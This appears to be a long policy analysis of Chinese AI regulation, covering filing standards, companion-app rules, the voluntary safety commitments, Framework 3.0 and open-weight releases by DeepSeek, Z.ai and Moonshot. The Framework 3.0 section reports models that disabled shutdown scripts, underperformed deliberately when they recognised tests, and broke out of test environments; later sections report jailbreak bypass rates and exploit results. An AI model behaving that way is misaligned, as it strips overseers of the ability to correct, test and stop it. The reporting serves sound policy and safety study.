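Companies also need to filter their training data, and should reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. An automated check of at least a tenth of the data has a stricter pass mark of 98%.

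Once a service is running, the standard requires the company to use software that detects illegal or unhealthy input, and suggests keywords and classifiers for this. The company must also suspend service to users who keep entering such material, and employ enough monitoring staff for the size of its service. DeepSeek's filter for R1, which uses a keyword list and a second model, closely resembles this design. DeepSeek had a commercial reason to filter its chatbot anyway, but a company that didn't have Chinese rules in mind from the start might not have used the same filter both to enforce local policies and to block bomb-making advice.

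The standard defines "model-generated content" as what the model itself produces, before any other processing. The 90% mark therefore applies to the model's unfiltered output, so developers are not supposed to rely on a service filter alone. They have to train acceptable behaviour into the weights. Officials could check this using the test accounts without the added filter.

DeepSeek's published results raise doubt about how strictly officials apply the 90% mark. In DeepSeek's own safety test, 74.8% of R1's answers were safe without the filter and 91.5% were safe with it, so only the filtered service would pass. DeepSeek used its own questions and grading, so R1 could have done better on an official test. Either the official questions are easier, officials judge answers differently, or they accept results from the filtered service.

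Four of the nine developers, Alibaba's cloud division, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax, helped draft the standard. Their staff presumably understood the requirements early, but this doesn't seem to have helped with other kinds of safety. In CAISI's tests of biology refusals and hijacking, DeepSeek's models did worse than those of Z.ai, which did not help draft the standard.

### Why passing doesn't require a dangerous-capability evaluation

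The 31 risks do not include help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks or loss of human control. The closest entries are the promotion of terrorism or violence, harm to people's health, and a general category for other illegal content. A company could add questions about weapons to its test bank under these headings, but the test would measure only how often the model gives unacceptable answers, not how much the model could help a determined person who got around its refusals.

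The scoring is also better suited to testing for objectionable content than for severe risks. A 90% pass mark allows a model to give 100 bad answers in 1,000. That may be tolerable if the bad answers contain insults or mild prejudice, but one complete recipe for a weapon could do serious harm even if the other 999 answers were good.

Because the scores pool all categories, a model could fail one category completely and still pass. In a bank of 2,000 questions, the promotion of terrorism might have the minimum of 50. Getting all 50 wrong would lower the model's score by 2.5 percentage points. In the bank of 500 questions the model should refuse, the same category might have only 20, and answering all of them would still leave a refusal rate of 96%. If the model did perfectly elsewhere, it would pass both tests. An official who noticed the pattern would surely object, but the pass marks don't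 require officials to check for it.

Dangerous-capability evaluations would also have to cover what models do with tools over many steps. Under the standard, providers should watch for malicious inputs and check their software for vulnerabilities and backdoors. These measures protect the service from attackers, but they don't show whether the model could attack someone else's network or whether an agent would tamper with its own shutdown script.

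In the 2024 predecessor to its 2025 standard, available as AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, TC260 told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks. The 2025 standard omits that instruction. TC260 may have moved the subject to its non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers weapons and loss of control.

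Regulators could ask about severe risk during filing without changing the standard, and some may do so. But a company that prepares only for the published requirements can complete the filing without measuring what malicious users could do with its model.

### The same rules, different burdens

The content rules burden companies with large consumer services most. ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba all offer chatbots to ordinary Chinese users, who ask about anything and share screenshots of the answers. More users also mean more monitoring staff, more complaints and more ways for a political mistake to become public.

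Business software is usually less exposed to these rules. Bit Wise found that the hurdles were significantly higher for consumer products than for business products, and suggested that this could push developers towards business customers or foreign launches. However, officials reportedly asked for filings for some products meant only for businesses. Baidu registered its ERNIE model once for its consumer app and website and again for its business products under the older algorithm procedure.

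Labelling rules add a burden that depends on what a model generates. The Interim Measures already required labels on generated images and video under the January 2023 deep-synthesis rules. Those rules also cover generated voices, music and virtual characters, according to the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026). More detailed labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers must visibly label generated content that could mislead people and put hidden labels in the file's metadata. Platforms must check files for the hidden labels and tell viewers when content is, or may be, AI-generated.

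ByteDance and Tencent have to label AI-generated content in two roles, because they make generative models and also run the platforms where people share the results. A start-up that sells a coding model has far less to label. The labels can help people recognise a fake video, but they don't stop a model from making it, and someone running an open video model at home can leave them out.

### Companion apps

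The rules for companion apps, in force since 15 July 2026, have the most uneven effects. They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of talking in order to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants, educational tools and ordinary question-answering are exempt (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026), so most of what Moonshot or DeepSeek offers would be too. MiniMax is much more exposed because it has built companion apps, Xingye in China and Talkie abroad.

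A provider may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member, and needs a parent's consent before offering other companion services to a child under 14. It must identify minors, move them to a restricted mode and let their parents block particular characters or limit spending. When adults show signs of dependence, the provider must remind them that they are talking to a machine and tell them, after every two hours of continuous use, how long they have been on the app.

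The guardrails must also respond to a user's state of mind. If someone shows extreme emotion, the service must produce calming content and encourage the person to seek help. If it detects a threat to life, such as suicidal intent, the provider must intervene and notify a guardian or emergency contact. A draft from December 2025 would have required a human to take over the conversation. The agencies dropped this requirement from the final version, which also covers fewer services but protects children more strongly, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026).

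Meeting these duties takes different technology from a list of forbidden political words. A keyword filter may catch "suicide", but it will miss a suicidal user who only says goodbye, and it can't tell whether someone is becoming dependent on a character. A company has to follow a conversation over time and estimate the user's age, which means handling more intimate data. It can't train its models on sensitive personal information from the conversations without separate consent.

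A provider must submit a safety assessment before launch and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores have to check the assessment before listing the app. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when someone comes to harm, but the authorities can also order a company to stop the service.

The rules also conflict with the way companion apps make money, because their users pay for attachment. Providers may not flatter users excessively or make them emotionally dependent. Chen Liang, who heads the AI law school at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told the state news site 新华网 that he expects companies to stop pursuing maximum "stickiness" (*人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, 2026).

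Some platforms took agent features offline around the time the rules began. 新华网's commentary *恪守向上向善 AI产业方能行稳致远* (2026) presented this as a sign that the industry had accepted compliance. It named no platforms, and some may have removed features because that was cheaper than making them comply. Only one of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October 2026 was a companion service, according to the CAC, though older apps may have filed earlier.

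These rules probably don't apply to MiniMax's Talkie. They cover services for the public in China, and Latham & Watkins thinks they are unlikely to apply to providers based abroad. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* noted that the December draft did not cover products for overseas users. MiniMax could therefore protect Chinese and American teenagers quite differently. If it keeps the same safeguards in both apps, another pressure must explain it, such as foreign law or the cost of maintaining two systems.

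### Weights published abroad

The rules apply least to weights published on a foreign website. The standard defines a service as something a company provides to the public through an interface, and a downloadable file doesn't clearly fit that definition. People abroad who run the model don't have to block keywords or report users to the CAC.

Even so, the rules affect what foreign users download. A developer that trains a model to pass filing will usually publish the same weights, because maintaining a second version costs money. The China Media Project put its Uyghur question to DeepSeek's R1-0528 through OpenRouter, an outside service that gives access to many companies' models. The stock reply, a paragraph about the state's care for ethnic cultures, probably came from the model itself, because the filter that DeepSeek described for R1 retracts answers rather than writing them.

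A stricter rule could resemble the standard's requirements for models that run on a device, which must come with a keyword filter, safety logs and regular updates. Three of the services filed in September and October 2026 run on phones. A manufacturer can build these safeguards into its product, but a model downloaded on its own doesn't include them.

### Do content rules help or crowd out other safety work?

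The optimistic view is that filing has forced every large developer to learn how to test a model. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the rules mainly target content and security rather than catastrophe. But it argues that China already has pre-release assessments, continuous monitoring and numerical pass marks, and could extend them to severe risks.

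Zhang and colleagues' argument is persuasive about the institutions, because Chinese officials can try a model before the public does and delay its release until they are satisfied. They also see the pass marks as a sign that regulators are willing to set safety standards based on capability, which is less convincing. The marks measure whether a model's answers are acceptable rather than its capabilities, so a weak model and a very dangerous one could both score 94%.

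Some of the technical skills developed for content control carry over to safety work. A team that can train a classifier to recognise separatism can train one to recognise requests for nerve agents, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard covers both politics and weapons in one model. Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse improved in early 2026 while safety against loss of control stagnated. This is consistent with skills carrying over, since Chinese developers have had years of practice in blocking bad answers. But misuse is easier to train against than loss of control in any country, so the finding is weak evidence that Chinese rules had an effect.

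The pessimistic view is that censorship takes money and attention away from other safety work. Developers interviewed at the 2026 World AI Conference described the existing rules as burdensome, according to Asia Society. People close to the regulators defined safety mainly as security and control of information, and paid comparatively little attention to weapons. A safety team that must update a keyword library every week and its test questions every month can easily put off work that no regulator requires.

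DeepSeek's record partly supports this view. Its safety test of R1 had topics for gambling and marriage ethics but none for biological weapons, and attackers easily got past V4 Pro's safeguards at launch. DeepSeek had helped write the content standard, so it clearly had people who understood safety testing, but their skills did not automatically protect its models against severe misuse.

That does not show that content work used up the budget. None of the nine developers publishes how much it spends on political filtering and how much on severe risk. A company freed from content rules might also spend the savings on a faster model rather than on biosecurity. Mistral, a European company, does not have to file with Chinese regulators, yet by June 2026 it had not published a safety framework either. One company can't settle the question, but its example makes it hard to blame content rules alone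 for thin work on severe risk.

If complying with content rules strongly crowded out work on severe risks, the companies with the biggest Chinese audiences should do the least of that work relative to their size. Tencent and ByteDance publish safety results for a smaller share of their releases than the start-ups do, but differences in how companies count releases could explain the gap. If the rules instead built broad testing skill, these two companies should have unusually robust models because they have had the most practice. Outside testers have published too little about Tencent's Hunyuan and ByteDance's Doubao to check this.

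The better-tested pair, Z.ai and DeepSeek, fits neither prediction well. Both offer chatbots to the Chinese public under the same rules, and both gave evasive answers about Uyghur culture. Yet Z.ai did better in CAISI's tests. Content rules can explain the similarities between the two models, but something else must have led Z.ai to go further on biology and hijacking.

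## Chinese policy on severe risks

Z.ai, which did better than DeepSeek on biology and hijacking, was the only Chinese company to sign an international pledge on severe AI risks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The pledge may have influenced its safety work. Chinese policy may have too, because officials and state institutes have written a good deal about severe risks since the summit, although very little of it binds developers.

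| Text | Issued by | Binding? | What it asks about severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Commitments (December 2024, expanded July 2025) | Industry groups, with CAICT in the lead | No | Testing before release; since 2025, attention to misuse in "frontier fields" |
| Revised Cybersecurity Law (2025) | National legislature | Yes | Mentions AI but creates no new duties for developers |
| Ethics-review measures (April 2026) | Government | Yes | Review committees |
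| Safety benchmark (announced July 2026) | A centre under the industry ministry | In preparation | Very little |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | TC260 | No | Guidance on deceptive models, cyberattacks and loss of control, among many other risks |

### What the companies promised

The 17 companies that signed the AI Safety Commitments in December 2024 promised to look for severe threats by red-teaming their models, which means attacking them as a malicious user would. They also promised to be open about their models' abilities and limits, and to set up internal structures for security. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) found the wording similar, and sometimes identical, to that of the Seoul commitments.

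The main difference is that the Seoul commitments centre on red lines, which require a company to decide in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous and what it will do if a model reaches them. The Chinese text has no red lines, but it covers data and infrastructure protection in more detail and includes a promise to take suitable precautions with open-source projects. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive to a government that wants AI to boost the economy and was trying to reassure technology companies after an earlier crackdown.

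A developer that promises to test its model but sets no red line can keep that promise whatever the tests find. It could red-team the model, learn that it gives a novice real help with a nerve agent, and release it anyway.

CAICT and several research institutes published an expanded version of the safety commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. It came from a network called the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the network as a pivotal development for Chinese policy on frontier AI. The full text of the commitments appears in IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025). Companies that sign must name a person responsible for safety, red-team every model before releasing or updating it, and tell the public about its risks in model documentation or service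 agreements.

The expanded version adds a promise to assess how people might misuse AI in "frontier fields", but doesn't list them. For large models, it prioritizes testing general reasoning and decision-making, along with performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could therefore focus on testing whether its model gives sound medical advice without ever testing whether it could help someone alter a virus. Each company also sets its own "realistic" risk baselines.

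CAICT said it would follow up with the signatories through disclosure and testing. Its test results are mostly anonymous, so they don't help outsiders check which signatories kept their promises.

### Did signing lead to action?

Companies that signed in Seoul promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai still had not done so by June 2026. Mistral, which signed the same pledge, had not published one either, so the failure was not limited to Chinese companies.

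Z.ai did take other steps in the spirit of the pledge. It answered the institute's survey and published an evaluation note with GLM-5.3. Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that Z.ai also released the model in stages. But Z.ai may have signed because it already cared more about these risks or wanted foreign contacts, in which case the signature reflected its attitude rather than causing it. An invitation alone doesn't explain why Z.ai signed, since the organisers had approached other Chinese companies too. Singer cautions that those companies did not necessarily stay away for lack of interest.

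The Chinese pledge is a better test because several of the nine developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed the same text. DeepSeek later released V4 with weak safeguards and no published safety results, while Alibaba built protections against cyberattacks and weapons requests into Qwen4-Max. The pledge can't explain this difference because both companies signed it, though it may have made each of them somewhat more careful.

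DeepSeek may not have broken the pledge by publishing so little, because signatories promised to describe a model's abilities and limits, not to publish test results.

### Framework 3.0

TC260 published the third annual version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. It wrote this version with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework is much more specific about loss of control than the content standard that companies use for filing.

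TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that a model may acquire permissions and outside resources without authorisation to finish a task. It warns that a model may also deceive its testers or hide what it can do. TC260 cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately did worse once they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment and into real computer systems to improve their scores. Two months later, Concordia AI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro had disabled shutdown scripts.

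TC260 also warns that AI lets unskilled attackers carry out complex cyberattacks by giving instructions in plain language, and that an agent with a legitimate task might start an attack by itself. It says models might improve themselves faster than people can predict or control.

The framework's opening principles are less clear about what should happen when safety conflicts with progress. TC260 calls innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), and in the same sentence makes preventing risk the starting point and the goal of governance. It wants regulators to tolerate mistakes with new technology by using regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out products under supervision, but to act promptly if a risk threatens the public, national security or human survival. A developer whose model did badly in a test for biological risks could use these principles to justify either launching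 it or holding it back.

TC260 also proposes working towards shared principles on catastrophic risks, which suggests that it doesn't think China has such principles yet. The guidelines for companies that develop models take up only about two pages of the Chinese text, compared with nine for an appendix on managing the risks of agents.

The framework is voluntary, but companies have reason to read it closely. 文禹衡, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, called it a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies, and expected companies that follow it to gain customers' trust, in an interview published by 华侨网 (*新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that version 2.0 could preview future technical standards and possibly regulation.

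王志伟, an official at a technical centre under the CAC, said that China urgently needed regular professional testing of safety guardrails, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). 李阳春, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described a system in which companies assess themselves, outside organisations verify the results and regulators make spot checks. Applied to severe risks, this system would resemble filing with an independent tester added.

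### Scientists and officials

Chinese scientists write about severe AI risks far more often than officials do. SemiAnalysis read 102 texts by Chinese experts and officials and found that 86% of those by technical scientists discussed frontier or loss-of-control risks, compared with 23% of those by officials. These figures measure how often each group raised the subject, not how much it worried them. An official who has to cover jobs, industry and content in one speech has less room for loss of control than a computer scientist writing about AI safety. Still, differences in subject matter can't easily explain such a wide gap. The gap helps explain why the most alarming Chinese documents have the least legal force, since scientists can help draft a voluntary framework but officials decide what becomes compulsory.

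State institutes also differ on how urgent the problem is. In late 2025 CAICT acknowledged that humans could lose control of very advanced AI but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to AI Safety in China. The same newsletter reported that China's arms control white paper raised the risk of AI helping with dangerous chemicals, but not the risks of biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or of cyberattacks. Concordia AI noted that by September 2026 China's AI regulator was raising both loss of control and the combination of AI with biology. Officials may therefore be moving closer to the scientists' view.

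The Chinese government's 2025 emergency plan puts AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics. This shows that the government wants to be ready for AI incidents, but the plan doesn't require developers to test their models. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the listing as a sign that officials think AI could plausibly cause mass casualties soon, though the listing alone is weak evidence of that. TC260's September 2025 guidelines on responding to AI incidents explain how to classify and grade them but do not explicitly address frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

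### The missing AI law

A comprehensive law could have turned some of these warnings into duties. The government announced plans for one in 2023, and legal scholars soon wrote their own drafts, one led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and another by Zhang Linghan, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law. Both had several provisions relevant to frontier safety, according to *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by FAR.AI.

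Later legislative plans used different wording, which looked like a decision to shelve the law. Zhang disagrees, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. She argues that the approach is evolving and that lawmakers can add AI provisions to many existing laws, such as the road safety law, instead of passing a single new one.

Her argument makes sense for self-driving cars, which fit into an existing body of law, but less so for severe risks, which don't clearly fall under any existing law. The Cybersecurity Law was the best candidate for covering them, but when legislators added AI to it in 2025, they created no new obligations for developers and did not directly address the use of AI in cyberattacks. Later amendments could do more.

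Scholars published more draft laws in 2026, but these drafts may have little influence. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says that academics still debate AI governance intensely, while the government has become much more cautious. It says the CAC has stopped rushing out binding rules and maintains its influence through TC260's annual frameworks.

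Two other initiatives have, or could soon have, more practical force than the framework, but neither focuses on severe risks. The ethics-review measures of April 2026 require review committees, which gives safety staff a formal place to raise objections. DeepSeek's ethics committee may be a response to the measures. But a committee can judge only the evidence it receives, so its members could approve a model in good faith if nobody has tested its knowledge of biological weapons.

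The second initiative is a benchmark from a research centre under the industry ministry. The centre began recruiting companies and experts to help build it in July 2026, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, with stress tests for jailbreaks, hallucinations and data leaks. It will include 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as TC260's content standard, so the centre may well have adopted that standard's list, which leaves out weapons and loss of control. Better resistance to jailbreaks would help against misuse of any kind, but the benchmark as announced would not measure how dangerous a model is once a jailbreak succeeds.

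### A Chinese framework with red lines

In 2025, Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a detailed template that developers could follow. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* describes it as China's first comprehensive framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models.

The framework uses two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, and a model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. A red line marks an intolerable risk, and a developer whose model crosses it should suspend development or deployment. The laboratory has since used this approach to test models for skill at cyberattacks, manipulation, strategic deception, self-replication and AI research that escapes human control.

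Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai may have private thresholds, but they had published none as of June 2026. Ignorance is a poor explanation for this. Concordia AI, which helped write the framework, also tested V4 Pro for DeepSeek. Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which recommends setting thresholds in advance and testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. The report does not represent the companies' positions, but some of their employees are evidently familiar with the arguments for thresholds.

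Cost is a more likely reason. A red line matters most when a company has just finished its most capable model, which is also when a delay would lose it the most business. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, has less to lose by recommending a pause. A company may also worry that regulators would hold it to a threshold it had published, while competitors that had published none avoided the same scrutiny.

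The argument that developers' models are too weak to need red lines has become much less convincing since Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network.

Among the nine developers, DeepSeek comes closest to the Shanghai approach. Its December policy links test results to release decisions. The policy appeared 80 days after Framework 3.0, so TC260 may have influenced it, but DeepSeek had also just received Concordia AI's findings on V4 Pro. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 came before Framework 3.0, though the company could have known the framework's contents in advance if it helped draft it.

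### How companies use their discretion

A company cannot legally open its chatbot to the Chinese public without running the content tests required for filing, but it faces no penalty for skipping a biology evaluation. If that evaluation would delay a launch by three weeks, managers decide whether to run it based on what they believe about the risk, what customers want and which rules they expect in future.

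The expectation of binding rules can affect what companies do even while the rules are soft. In 2019 and 2020, working groups of the AI Industry Alliance, which organised the 2024 pledge, made recommendations and drew up an industry pledge. Singer says these became the foundation for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the same thing happened with severe risks, companies that had already built the tests would adapt more quickly. Regulators would not need a new procedure, since they could add biological weapons to the existing self-assessments, as *AI Policy in China* points out.

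Managers at Chinese AI companies could reasonably expect different government responses to a very powerful model. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes three possible responses to a Chinese model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos. In the first, the government barely intervenes. In the second, ministries get access first, then trusted companies, and consumers get limited access later. In the third, the model stays inside laboratories and ministries, and the public hears only rumours. A company that expects the first response gains little from preparing a staged release, while one that expects the second would want the controls ready.

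Beijing's public statements can also be read both ways. In September 2026 the foreign ministry dismissed a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering". Later that month, on a visit to Washington, Xi Jinping said that AI must stay under human control. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and open a channel for incidents, but not to slow development. The safest response for a developer is probably to add safeguards that don't delay a launch much. Refusal training is less likely to cause a long delay than a promise to stop at a red line.

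Companies are also free to withdraw a commitment after they make it. No Chinese rule required DeepSeek to post its December policy or to keep it online.

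## Open weights and decisions about release

A company can't take back a model's weights once other people have copied them, whereas DeepSeek could remove its safety policy from its website after a day. Even Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model when Moonshot released it, would fit on one ordinary hard drive, since it takes up about 1.4 terabytes in compressed form (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*).

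### Why companies give their models away

Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but decided to open it after seeing how much attention DeepSeek got for R1. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, explained that a company can become famous by opening its model and then earn money from its API and from partnerships. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes him on a second motive, trust, saying that Americans "just don't accept your API" if you are a Chinese company. Customers who download the weights can run the model on their own servers without sending their data to China.

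Fame also helps start-ups attract investors and staff. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) adds that Chinese companies have too few chips to serve all their users while also training the next model. Scientific American reported that in July 2026, three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights let companies with spare chips run the model for customers Moonshot couldn't serve.

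Alibaba has a different reason for releasing open weights. It sells cloud computing, and programmers who build on a free Qwen model may later rent Alibaba's servers to run it. By March 2026, other people had published more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

The Chinese government also benefits from open weights. Chipmakers can adapt their hardware to a model whose weights they can study, and banks, ministries and the military can run it offline on confidential data. Cheung and Wang see official support for open weights as a deliberate response to American limits on chip exports.

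A start-up that withholds a model for safety reasons gives up publicity, foreign users and perhaps job applicants, while its rivals keep releasing theirs.

### How publication changes the incentives

If users discover a new jailbreak for a hosted model, the company can adjust its filter the same day and search its records for other cases. It can't correct copies that people have already downloaded, so anyone who has the April version of V4 Pro can keep using it even though DeepSeek released a safer update in August.

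Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can still decide what the model learns and whether to release it. This should encourage open-weight developers to test more thoroughly and put more of their safety work into the model itself.

Publishing a model's weights can also weaken the developer's incentive to make the model itself safer. The developer no longer sees how people misuse the model, and the harm happens on someone else's servers. Its paying customers still get the filters on its hosted service, so a company that cares mainly about its reputation with them could improve those filters and do little to make the weights safer.

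### Z.ai delays the weights of GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and released the weights two weeks later, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes the delay to cybersecurity risk.

Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* explains that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that Z.ai improved it only by extending post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial training on a huge body of text. Z.ai said that the model's cyber capabilities grew faster than expected during the extended post-training.

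The evaluation note that SemiAnalysis singled out came with the launch. But Z.ai had not published a safety framework by June, so outsiders had no earlier commitment to judge the results against.

Outside tests suggest that Z.ai had good reason for caution. CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model it had evaluated for cyber capability and was about four months behind the American frontier. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted Mythos to a select group of American organisations in April, as Shen (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 to the public four months later.

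Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," it wrote. On launch day it announced a programme that lets open-source maintainers have a GLM model scan their code for bugs, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The staged release gave these maintainers two weeks to start looking for flaws before attackers could download the model. Two weeks may be enough to fix a bug, but many organisations take longer to install the fix.

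The delay itself was not unusual. Moonshot also launches its models through its own service first.

| Model | Launch | Weights public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 27 July | 11 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | Late August | About 14 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 October | 5 November | 12 days |

A gap of this length between launch and publication also makes commercial sense, because customers can get the model only from its developer during those days. The gap is therefore weak evidence of caution unless the company uses the time to test or change the model. Z.ai at least gave a safety reason and published an evaluation, but it acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified the weights.

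### Moonshot removes cyber data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI tried to change what its model could do. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. The model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as that training progressed.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material mixed into the general mid-training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Mid-training is a stage between the initial training and the final tuning. Moonshot removed the security material and tasks but kept the general coding tasks.

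It then measured the effect on an internal benchmark of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and must gain enough control of the program to run arbitrary code. A version trained without the data removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81.0% for the released version.

Few developers publish a comparison like this, which shows that removing the data lowered the model's success rate by only about a tenth. The released model was still better at these tasks than Kimi K3, so the rest of the post-training had added more hacking ability than the data removal took away. Much of the remaining ability probably comes from general programming skill. A model that can analyze how a program manages memory can often work out how to break it, and Moonshot could hardly remove that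 ability without making the model worse at its main job.

The 81% also looks surprisingly high compared with the results from UK AISI and CAISI, where Kimi K3 never achieved this kind of control on ExploitBench. The newer model is stronger, but Moonshot's tasks may also be easier.

Moonshot justified the release by saying that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The company doesn't want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), a Reuters story.

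This principle has a sensible basis, because a weaker model adds less to what criminals can do if they can already use a stronger one. But they can use a closed model only through a service that may refuse their requests, record them or close their accounts. An equally capable model without those controls is more useful to them.

The principle also sets no fixed limit on the capabilities of a released model. Suppose a closed model released in January can break into a hospital network by itself. An open model with the same ability would not extend the frontier if released in April, so the principle would allow Moonshot to publish it. A red line like the one Shanghai AI Laboratory proposes would prohibit the release, however capable closed models had become.

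Moonshot had promised the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November. They appeared on Hugging Face early on 5 November Beijing time, when it was still 4 November in the United States. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the model's page on Hugging Face, lists a custom licence rather than a standard one such as MIT.

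Four days later, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reported that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests but with up to 99.4% after a simple bypass. Refusal training therefore gives little protection against anyone who knows the bypass, and the remaining protection comes from the data removal, which has a modest effect.

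### ByteDance keeps control, and DeepSeek gives it up

ByteDance keeps its leading Doubao models on its own servers, so it can monitor their use and change their filters at any time. It probably needs the publicity from open weights less than a start-up does, since it already has popular apps and more than a million cloud customers. Commercial motives would be enough to explain this choice even if ByteDance had no concern about severe risk.

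Alibaba's internal debate over releasing weights also seems to have been commercial. Chinese media reported in January 2026 that the company's technical staff wanted to publish all the weights, while managers prioritized API revenue. According to Cheung and Wang, the disagreement may have contributed to the departure of Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer, Zhou Jingren.

A company that keeps a model's weights closed for commercial reasons also gains the ability to control misuse. It is unclear how well ByteDance uses that ability, because outsiders have published so few tests of Doubao.

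DeepSeek gave up more control with V4 than Z.ai or Moonshot did with their models. It released the weights under the MIT licence and published no safety results with them. V4 Pro was well behind the best public American models, so Moonshot's principle would have allowed the release, but DeepSeek did not give this reasoning in its V4 documents.

These cases show that open release alone doesn't determine how careful a developer is. Moonshot changed the training data, while Z.ai evaluated the model and delayed releasing its weights. DeepSeek reported no such steps for V4, though it may have taken some privately.

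Alibaba's behavior is harder to explain with the theory. It removed data on cyberattacks from the training data for Qwen4-Max, a closed model, even though it could have relied on filters. It may have done so because it reuses training data in its smaller open models, such as Qwen4-35B-A3B, or because it wanted more than one layer of protection. If the second reason is right, a company's general attitude to risk matters more than whether a particular model is open.

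### Chinese proposals for tiered rules

Chinese officials were discussing limits on open models before any limits appeared in draft rules. In early July 2026, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2026).

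The three companies then made different choices. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed in November, and ByteDance's best models stayed closed. The meeting may have made all three more cautious, but it didn't produce a common policy.

On 17 July Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that countries should encourage open source. Some observers took this as a decision to support open weights whatever the risks. Webster disagrees, because Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. He thinks the government had not yet decided how to balance openness with security.

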